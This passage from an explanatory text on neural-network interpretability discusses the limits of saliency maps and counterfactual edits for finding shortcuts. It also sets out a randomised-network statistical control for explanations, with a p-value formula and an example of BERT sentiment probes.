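The last row shows a limit of both methods. A saliency map can't highlight a missing tag, and an edit can add one only if a person or program proposes it first. A radiologist might know that hospitals label their images differently, or a developer might notice the tags in the training data. A search program such as MiCE can also propose edits, but only ones its editor can produce, and an editor trained to rewrite words can't change a file's compression or blur an image's background.

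*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may detect unknown shortcuts after all. It tests whether explanations from models with a shortcut can be distinguished from those of models without one. This is useful for comparing explanation methods, but the engineer with the knee X-rays has only one network. Even if its maps contain subtle signs of a shortcut, she has no maps from a shortcut-free network to compare them with.

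### Randomised networks as a control

Developers can always make a comparison network by randomising the one they have. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes this as a standard control for every explanation. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The usual analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it ran many statistical tests without correcting for their number.

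The proposal turns the randomisation test of Adebayo and colleagues into a statistical one. The analyst chooses a measure $T$ of how good an explanation is, and calculates it for the trained network and for $B$ randomised copies. The p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of randomised copies with } T \text{ at least as high}}{B + 1}.$$

With 20 copies, the smallest possible value is $1/21$, or about 0.048.

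The choice of control can reverse a conclusion. In one experiment, researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the sentiment of film reviews from BERT's internal states. The probes did better than chance at every layer, but not significantly better at any layer than probes trained on 100 randomised copies of BERT. The experiments tested only probes, on BERT and a 160-million-parameter language model, so they don't show how saliency methods would perform.

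For saliency, the paper suggests letting $T$ be the correlation between the scores and measured intervention effects. A perfectly faithful method would fail this test because it is faithful to random networks too. In a linear model, for example, IG scores match the effects of setting features to their baseline values whatever the weights, so the correlation is 1 for the trained model and for every randomised copy, and the p-value is also 1.

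A better version would measure the edit effects only on the trained network, then check how well maps from the randomised copies predict them. Suppose the trained network's map has a correlation of 0.6 with those effects. If maps from the randomised copies reach 0.55, most of that correlation comes from the input, as with an edge detector that outlines a bird. If their correlations are near zero, the trained network's map contains information about what the network learned. This version needs little extra computation, because the analyst makes the edits once and each randomised copy requires only a new map.
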